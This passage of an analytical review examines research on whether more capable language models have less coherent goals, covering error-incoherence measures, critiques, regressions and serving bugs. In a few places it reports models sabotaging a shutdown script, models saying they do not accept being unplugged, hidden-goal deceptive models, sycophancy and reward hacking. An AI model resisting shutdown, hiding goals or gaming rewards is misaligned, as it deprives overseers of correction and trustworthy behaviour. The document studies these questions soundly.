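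*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) elicits a model's beliefs as well as its choices, in order to separate factual mistakes from unusual preferences. It too reports that models fall short of maximising expected utility.

### Does the ranking survive a change of task?

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes and five models. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. The overall rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 60.8% of a model's outcomes moved significantly in rank between at least two settings. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as money for a life, was typically about 2.5 times as high in one setting as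 in another.

Trhlik and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama 3.1 8B the least, which would suggest that more capable models are less coherent across tasks. But this ranking comes from counting statistically significant changes, which are easier to detect in a model that answers consistently within each setting. The size of the changes does not follow the same pattern. Outcomes moved by an average of 2.7 places in Llama 8B, 2.6 in Claude and 1.5 in Llama 70B.

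## Do more capable models fail in less consistent ways?

A model's mistakes can also be evidence about its goals. They should be much the same each time if the model is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, and vary if it has no steady goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", that agents tend to behave less coherently the more intelligent they are.

### Fourteen people and sixty names

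Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with 14 acquaintances who had backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people, including one of the four, then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

The coherence group read one question phrased three ways: how well a single fixed utility function would explain the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and had no one rank both intelligence and coherence. The entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group ranked as less coherent, among living creatures,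 institutions and machine learning models alike.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. The three versions of the question can also have different answers. Describing someone who cares about her family, her job and her garden takes a complicated utility function, which makes her less coherent on the first version, but she isn't undermining herself. Sohl-Dickstein raised the further problem that people may find a clever animal's aims harder to make out. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look less so. He called the survey a pilot, and it measured people's impressions of the AI systems of early 2023.

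### Thirty attempts at each question

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured models' errors instead of collecting opinions. They defined error-incoherence as the fraction of a model's total error (squared bias plus variance) that comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question.

Two of the tests, MMLU and a set of hard science questions called GPQA, were multiple-choice. For these, the researchers used ten random sets of worked examples and three attempts per set, so the variance includes a model's sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. In a third test, SWE-bench, a model tries to fix reported faults in real software, and small programs called unit tests check the result. The last group of questions concerned safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals.

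An answer to a multiple-choice question can be a set of probabilities, f, over the options. If y puts all the probability on the right option and f̄ is the average answer over all attempts (a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1), then

error = D(y‖f̄) + average of D(f̄‖f),

where D is the KL divergence. The first term takes the place of squared bias and the second is the variance. A model that puts 70% on the same wrong option every time has only bias. One that swings between near-certainty about the right option and near-certainty about a wrong one has a great deal of variance. The researchers got similar results with the Brier score, which uses squared differences between probabilities.

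### Longer reasoning

In the clearest result, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning on GPQA and with the number of actions it took on SWE-bench. Hägele and colleagues sorted questions into equal-sized groups by the average number of tokens a model spent on them. The rise on GPQA was almost identical for every size of Qwen3, although the larger models got more questions right.

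The open-ended safety questions have no right answer to measure bias against, so the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far the answers to the same question spread out. With few exceptions, the spread grew as the reasoning got longer. On a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

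Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sohaib Imran asked whether this made the result obvious. He argued that models make more mistakes on complex tasks and nothing suggests that they become more coherently misaligned there, so variance must make up a larger share of their error. This doesn't follow, because mistakes can be consistent too. A student who believes that heavy objects fall faster will get many hard physics questions wrong in the same way. Hard questions could have produced mainly errors of that kind. In these tests, both consistent error and variance grew, but variance grew faster.

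The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. They split the attempts at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. This is better evidence, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model might reason for longer because it is undecided. Another critic on LessWrong suggested that the questions themselves could be the cause, since for some of them a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument could support any of several.

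In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues deliberately increased the amount of reasoning by raising the models' reasoning budgets. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused scattered errors, error-incoherence should have risen. The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps a model correct itself. To look for signs of this, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. They found no clear pattern on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use was associated with higher error-incoherence.

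Combining several attempts reduces scatter much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question and averaged them in sets of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the set, while the bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance are both 0.2 for a single attempt, error-incoherence is 50%. Averaging four attempts would cut the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 20%. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent usually can't retry an action such as deleting a file or sending a payment.

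### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

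As the models grew, squared bias shrank at a similar rate in every group of questions, but variance shrank much more slowly on the hardest ones. Variance can therefore make up a larger share of a model's errors even as it falls.

Results for GPQA were similar. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions also tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did when the researchers fitted both together.

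### What happens on a pass-or-fail test

Part of the pattern by size may come from the arithmetic of the measure. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the paper's formula for SWE-bench. Suppose a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The average result is p and the target is 1, so

- squared bias = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- squared error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p
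- error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single pass-or-fail test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model's pass rate on a hard test rises from 10% to 60%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and it looks far more incoherent only because it has improved. A model that fails in a different way every time scores 0, the same as a model that repeats one mistake, because the test records only that it failed.

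For a set of tests, the researchers add up the variances and the errors before dividing:

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p).

This is an average of the pass rates that gives the most weight to the tests a model fails most often. An improvement can therefore raise or lower the average, as in this invented example with two tests.

| Model | Pass rate on hard test | Pass rate on easy test | Total error | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
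|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Improved on the hard test | 60% | 60% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Improved on the easy test | 10% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A model looks more coherent when it masters the easy test, because this removes a scattered error and leaves a consistent one. But it looks less coherent as it makes progress on the hard test, where a consistent error becomes a scattered one. Qwen3 shows much the same pattern, which could arise without any change in how steady the models' goals are.

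The formulas for multiple-choice questions are different, but the effect is similar in at least one case. If a model with accuracy p picks one of four options each time and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong ones, its error-incoherence under the Brier score is (1 + 2p)/3, which also rises with accuracy. The main results use the KL version, so this arithmetic may explain only part of them.

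The arithmetic is less useful for explaining the result about length. On GPQA, accuracy fell as reasoning got longer. On a single test, that fall would lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. A change in the mix of questions could still produce this rise. The arithmetic also helps interpret the comparison within questions on SWE-bench. If short attempts always pass one test and always fail another, while long attempts pass each test half the time, the average score is the same, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones.

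### Training a model to imitate an optimiser

Exam questions don't show how a model pursues a goal over many steps. Hägele and colleagues therefore trained small networks (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The training data contained 20,000 of the program's runs, each 4,096 steps long. The networks learned to write the next step digit by digit, as a language model writes text.

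Hägele and colleagues then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. They conclude that the networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over a long sequence.

The experiment isolates size well, but "variance" means something slightly different here. The networks always wrote their most likely next digit, so repeated attempts from one starting point would have been identical, and the variance must have come from differences between starting points. The smallest networks lost the path early and stalled, which kept their variance low. A network that stalls halfway down is consistently wrong, but its stopping point isn't its goal.

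### Why the researchers expect scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues offer two arguments about what causes error-incoherence, though they did not test for causes. The first starts from the fact that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning its current state determines, perhaps with some randomness, what it does next. As it writes or acts, it moves through a very large space of possible states. Only a tiny fraction of dynamical systems behave as if they were minimising one fixed quantity, and training has to make a model one of them. The researchers think this is harder for more capable models, which can reach more states and take more actions.

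Their second argument is that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. That is true, but consistent errors build up too. Suppose each step of a task adds a fixed error b and an independent random error with variance s². After n steps the squared bias is n²b² and the variance is ns², so

error-incoherence = s² / (s² + nb²).

With s = 1 and b = 0.1, variance's share of the error is 99% after one step, 50% after 100 steps and 1% after 10,000. Longer tasks would therefore make the model look more coherent, which is the opposite of what the researchers found. Variance's share can rise only if random errors compound, as when an early mistake changes every later decision, or if the model corrects its consistent errors better than its random ones, both of which are plausible for a language model.

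The researchers also divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec.

The first part, which is learned, is the average gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. The second comes from misspecification, the gap between the objective developers used and the one they intended. If a reward model scores confident detail highly and the assistant learns to invent details, most of that error belongs to the second part, because the assistant is doing what training rewarded.

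Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks involved little misspecification, since the questions had right answers. They worry that where an objective is badly specified, the second part would dominate as greater capability shrinks both the first part and the variance. They conclude that research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, is relatively more important. They did not measure the two parts separately in any of their experiments. But if they are right, training on flawed human ratings would make the errors of more capable models more consistent, which counts against the idea that subjective objectives make goals less coherent as scale increases.

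### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

The fullest criticism came from the LessWrong writer RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026). He first objected that the paper switched between its technical measure of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent by the paper's measure, but that hardly shows that the model couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

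Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much better than one with the opposite balance, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent between copies of the model and over time. Another author of the paper conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. This author added that the team had not studied whether the mistakes within a single attempt fit together.

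RobertM is right about the measure. Suppose the rail assistant picks a train company at random each morning and books only that company's trains until evening. Its errors would look scattered when compared across days, even though it steadily pursues a wrong goal within each day. But the measure is still relevant to goals. One commenter defended the paper by arguing that a highly capable system with a fixed wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve it and would have little reason to vary what it does. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't of this kind. There are exceptions, such as rock-paper-scissors, where the best strategy is to be unpredictable.

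Hägele and colleagues have changed some of their wording. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". In the current abstract, they say this of the models' failures instead, but they still describe larger models as "more incoherent" than smaller ones in several settings. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper. In the revised post, they use the term "error incoherence", present their results as one piece of evidence about future failures, and say their framework reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. These revisions address much of the criticism of their wording. However, they still predict in the paper that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not fit the pursuit of any stable goal, and tests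 with known answers can't establish that.

### Do the results show that larger models are less coherent?

RobertM's second complaint was that the abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. He wrote that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. He pointed out that in Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. He softened the claim after a commenter, David Johnston, objected.

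Sohl-Dickstein answered that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison, the survey and the imitation optimiser, showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, while the language models gave a mixed result. The mixed result should count most for a question about language models, because the survey collected opinions and the optimiser networks were thousands of times smaller than the larger Qwen3 models. RobertM therefore has the stronger argument. The two sides largely agree on the facts, though, since the revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. RobertM's criticism doesn't refute the more modest claim that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

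They also disagreed about how far the results extend. RobertM thought the optimiser experiment provided almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, because the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that trends in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. He is right that trends in total error have held over a wide range of sizes. It is less clear that trends in the balance between two parts of the error will also hold, particularly since they already differ between easy and hard questions.

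RobertM raised an objection, taken from Claude Opus 4.5, to the argument from dynamical systems. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction of all dynamical systems, yet language models write it, because training doesn't choose systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said his point was that developers have to work for every useful property. But if the argument applies equally to every property, we can't use it to predict whether a model will learn to pursue goals reliably before or after it learns the right goal, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

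### Models that hide their goals

RobertM also argued that the paper almost ruled out by assumption deceptive models, which behave well until they get a chance to pursue a hidden goal. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, because such a model would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, and the decomposition would count this as bias.

That is true by definition, but it applies only if researchers measure the model while it is acting on the hidden goal. A deceptive model taking a science exam has no reason to answer differently from an honest one. Its errors would come from gaps in its knowledge and could be as scattered as any other model's. The experiments therefore neither support nor rule out the existence of deceptive models. A useful test would be to train a model to have a known hidden goal, give it tasks where the goal matters and tasks where it doesn't, and check whether error-incoherence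 is lower on the first kind.

Another LessWrong post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, separates causes of failure that the measure combines. An agent can lose track of important information it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have all the information and weigh it wrongly. Only the last is a fault in its values. The post proposes repeating the important information just before the decision, then giving the agent a way to request more. Failures that remain after both steps would point to the agent's values. The post's author expects lost information to explain most of the rise in incoherence with length, but did not run the tests. That explanation fits long coding tasks better than GPQA, where the question is short and the model has little to lose track of except its own reasoning.

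### Later studies

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Several later studies have examined the consistency of newer models, but with different measures.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the raw data from the original experiments and reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend to error-incoherence. The pass-or-fail calculation suggests how this can happen. A common measure is how often two attempts agree, which for a single test with pass rate p is p² + (1 − p)². When the pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, agreement rises from 52% to 82%, which makes the model look more consistent, but error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which makes it look less consistent. When the pass rate rises from 10% to 60%, both measures make the model look less consistent. *Towards a Science of AI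 Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses a conventional measure, whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails at the same task.

Graham and colleagues think much apparent incoherence has other causes, such as ambiguity. In one experiment they discuss, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems. The resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. Indifference is another cause. When researchers added a neutral option to a test about whose lives to save, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

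To exclude both causes, the team wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked a model each question 20 times, and another AI model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. They then calculated the effective number of positions from the share of answers in each group, with the formula Chawla and colleagues used to count rankings.

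Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 is perfect consistency. Individual models took a single position on between 71% and 94% of the questions. The researchers designed the test to detect only glaring contradictions, so they do not claim that these results prove the models coherent. Most scores are also so close to perfect that a trend with model size would be hard to detect.

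Copies of GPT-4.1 with narrow fine-tuning did much worse. When asked 20 times to describe itself, the copy fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. The two least consistent copies also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so a loss of ability may explain some of their contradictions. Mixing unrelated, harmless data into the training restored consistency in two models fine-tuned on politically slanted answers about economics. This trial was small, but it is evidence against the idea that more varied data makes a model less coherent.

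*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied 8,000 agent runs and found that the most accurate model was also the most consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Models were 82–87% accurate on tasks they approached consistently and 41–65% accurate on tasks they approached inconsistently, though much of that difference is probably due to how hard the tasks were. Consistency did not guarantee success on hard tasks, where the grader marked 52 of 61 consistent cases wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a form the grader did not recognise, but in the rest the agent repeatedly reached a wrong answer.

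*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (Shen and Yao, 2026) appears to provide direct counter-evidence. Shen and Yao gave models 20 attempts at each question and examined the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers concentrated on a single option more than chance would predict, especially in larger models and reasoning models. But selecting questions where the most common answer was wrong favours consistent errors. Larger models also fail fewer questions, and the ones they still fail may have an especially tempting wrong option.

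Both results can be true of the same question. If a model is right in 9 of 20 attempts and picks the same wrong option in the other 11, its wrong answers are as concentrated as possible, but its error-incoherence under the Brier score is 0.45 because it also switches between right and wrong answers.

*MortarBench* (2026) tests AI agents on mortgage applications, using two versions of the documents for each question. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to err on the second version after an error on the first as after a correct answer. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for a Mistral model. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. The ratios alone can't show this, because differences in difficulty between questions can also produce high ratios. Suppose a model always gets the same 90% of questions right and guesses on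 each version of the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. It would be wrong on the second version 50% of the time after an error on the first and 2.6% of the time after a correct answer, which gives a ratio of 19 without any false beliefs.

Some errors that look scattered are quite regular responses to particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that on problems that models almost always solve, the remaining failures are concentrated on a few of the values that researchers put into a problem template. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested models on 136 sets of four closely related prompts. A model's failure on one prompt only weakly predicted that it would fail the others in the set, so each model's failures look random across wordings. But different models tended to fail on the same wording. In one set on spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same version,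 which had 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three versions together.

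## Which capabilities have got worse in newer models, and why?

Users often complain that a new version of a model has got worse at something. Less coherent goals could cause this, because a model with conflicting goals would sometimes fail at tasks it has the skill to do. But a model's score can also fall for reasons unrelated to its goals.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | What has changed | Evidence for it |
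|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | The model can no longer do the task | The score stays low whatever the prompt, the examples or the time to reason, and only more training raises it |
| Changed default | The model can still do the task, but now does something else unless told otherwise | A different prompt or setting restores the score |
| Trade-off between objectives | Training gave up some of one quality to get more of another | Another score rose at the same time, and changing the weight on either objective moves the two scores in opposite directions |
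| Serving fault | The software or hardware that runs the model | The same weights do well on other machines, or the score recovers when engineers restore the old software |

Catastrophic overtraining, in which longer pre-training left a model slightly weaker after fine-tuning, may be a case of lost ability. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the models trained to be warm, which made more factual mistakes, look like trade-offs.

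If a score fell because the model's goals had become less coherent, the model would still have the ability and the servers would be working, but no single prompt would reliably restore the score and nothing else would have improved in exchange. The model would also act as if it had different goals from one attempt or setting to the next.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions. They asked each version to work out, step by step, whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

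The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite (not prime). Half were composite, so answering this way scores about 50%. The model had also stopped showing its work, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested it on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's default guess had changed and that it had never been good at the task. The March version typically listed the possible divisors but didn't do the division.

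The 84.0% comes from a revised test, for which Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers of their own. Their composites and Narayanan and Kapoor's were not equally hard. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes all of these. A model that called a number composite only when it ended in an even digit or a 5 would get all the primes and 67% of the random composites right, or about 84% overall. The match doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way, but it shows how both results could be correct.

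The decline on a second mathematical task is harder to explain by a change in the model's guess. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers there were in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so its ability to answer immediately had not declined. It had stopped writing out the steps when asked, and those steps had produced most of its right answers.

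Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions in general. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that slightly different prompts could still bring out the capability, which suggests that the model's default behavior had changed. They make a similar point about programming, where the June version scored lower because it added text around its code. The test checked only whether the whole output would run, not whether the code was correct.

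The June version gave nearly the same answer to every number and almost always ignored the request for steps. Its behaviour had become more uniform, so less coherent goals are a poor explanation for the decline.

### Confidence after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on a sample of MMLU questions, but the post-trained model was much less so.

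The two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose the evidence favours answer A over answer B by 70% to 30%, and the model gives A a probability of q. In pre-training, the average penalty is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. If reinforcement learning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is largest when q = 1. Prediction therefore rewards accurate probabilities, while a reward for right answers pushes the model towards certainty.

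This may not be the whole explanation for GPT-4, but it would mean that the model lost calibration in exchange for a better chance of producing the best answer. The calculation is the same whether a program or a rater supplies the reward, so it gives no reason to blame subjective objectives in particular. It also suggests that models become more consistent as they lose calibration, since a model that always answers A varies less than one that answers A 70% of the time.

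Overconfidence was still common two years later. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, reported calibration errors above 70% for every model tested. A model that claimed 80% confidence and was right 5% of the time would be off by 75 points. Without results for the same models before post-training, we can't tell how much of this overconfidence was a regression.

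### More answers and more inventions

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact. In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card describing their safety tests (OpenAI, 2025). On one of these tests, PersonQA, a set of questions on public facts about people, both models hallucinated more than o1, an earlier reasoning model.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
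|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column is the share of questions left unanswered, assuming that the other two columns are shares of all the questions. On that assumption, o3 answered 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones.

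Whether o3 is worse than o1 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. o1 leads by 31 points to 26 if a wrong answer cancels out a right one, but o3 leads by 42.5 to 39 if the penalty is halved. This looks like a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes, although OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the cause. That trade-off doesn't explain the results for o4-mini, which got fewer answers right and more wrong than either o1 or o3. OpenAI attributes this to o4-mini being a smaller model with less knowledge.

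Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures the habit of guessing more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it did not know. Among the leading models in autumn 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models had a rate of 4%, while Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

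A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A high rate also does not always mean many mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, which makes its rate about 57% (12 out of 21). A model that knew only 40% of the answers and guessed wrongly on a fifth of the rest would make just as many mistakes, but its rate would be 20%.

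Newer models do not consistently guess more. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors but abstained less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. The rate also fell by 38 percentage points between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but this is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51% because Artificial Analysis changed the set of questions in October.

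Changes of about 40 points between successive models from one company are hard to attribute to a general effect of scale, and easier to explain if developers are changing how training rewards or penalizes guessing. A test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now scores accuracy and hallucination separately, with weights of 10% and 5% in the overall index. A model with a hallucination rate of 92% is behaving consistently, since it almost always guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

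### Tasks where longer reasoning hurts

A model can also get worse at a task when it has more time to think. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, they told the model that you have an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 answered correctly nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. Accuracy dropped even when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, so longer reasoning was probably a cause of the errors and not just a sign that the question was hard.

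The models' written reasoning shows that they often went wrong by considering the simple answer and then returning to the irrelevant details. OpenAI's o3 resisted these distractions better but was misled by questions that resembled familiar puzzles. One question looked like the birthday paradox, which is about people in a room who share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. o3 did better when the question included more irrelevant text, apparently because this made the puzzle harder to recognise.

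In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With no time to reason, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more time, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it some other students' grades largely corrected this.

Less reasoning or a few examples brought these abilities back, so none of them had been lost. The failures most resemble a changed default, except that only the setting changed, within the same model. The mistakes were also fairly regular, as Claude models tended to follow distractions and o3 tended to apply memorised solutions. Neither pattern suggests a conflict between goals.

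Results on logic puzzles looked more like a loss of focus. The researchers collected five attempts at each puzzle and found that longer attempts were less accurate. The shortest attempts worked through the clues systematically, while the longest often tried one hypothesis after another and second-guessed correct deductions. But the results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. A model may have reasoned for longer because it was already struggling with the puzzle, which is also a possibility in the comparisons by Hägele and colleagues.

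One result concerns goals directly. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they were okay with being unplugged in favour of a better AI. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1, an open model. If Sonnet 4's stated wish to continue depends on how long it reasons, it has no stable preference about shutdown, so incoherent goals are a reasonable explanation for its result. But Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent trend of this kind, and most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy results.

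The researchers had to design special tasks, since accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned. More recent models seem to benefit from longer reasoning on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* compared low and high reasoning effort in 18 models from 2026. The largest gain in its measure of consistency was 32.3 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the largest loss was 1.3 points, within the margin of error. The exam's questions do not contain deliberate distractors, so this doesn't show that newer models would pass the tests from 2025.

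### Faults in the servers

In August 2025, users began to report that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run its models.

- A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
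- A faulty configuration sometimes gave high probabilities to words that did not belong, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

To outsiders, this could easily have looked like a model that had lost focus. The third bug depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run before it, so the same prompt might work once and then fail. The routing error tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong servers, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

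The evidence for a serving fault is strong. The second and third bugs did not affect platforms run by other companies, and Anthropic fixed the problems by correcting the routing and restoring earlier software, without retraining any model. It was less certain which models the compiler bug had affected, because Anthropic's engineers confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. Since the weights never changed, whatever goals the models had did not change either. But a researcher measuring error-incoherence through Anthropic's service that month might still have found an increase.

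### Regressions in 2026 releases

GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, was a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol in most respects. Its rating in Artificial Analysis's test of long office tasks was about 90 points higher, which on the usual scale means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Its analysis was better, but its work was less well presented. This could be a trade-off between the two qualities, or equally a change in how the model presents its work by default. Asking GPT-6 Astra explicitly for a polished document would help show which explanation is right.

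The data in *Humanity's First Exam* contain a larger regression. Each model attempts every question six times. To measure consistency, the researchers calculate the chance that four attempts at each of the four related questions in a set, 16 answers in all, would all be right. For a question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

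where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They then multiply the results for the four questions. The measure is strict. If a model gets five of six attempts right on one question and is perfect on the other three, it scores only 5/15, or 33%, for the set.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Average reasoning tokens | Consistency on mathematical and symbolic tasks | Consistency on all tasks |
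|---|---|---|---|---|
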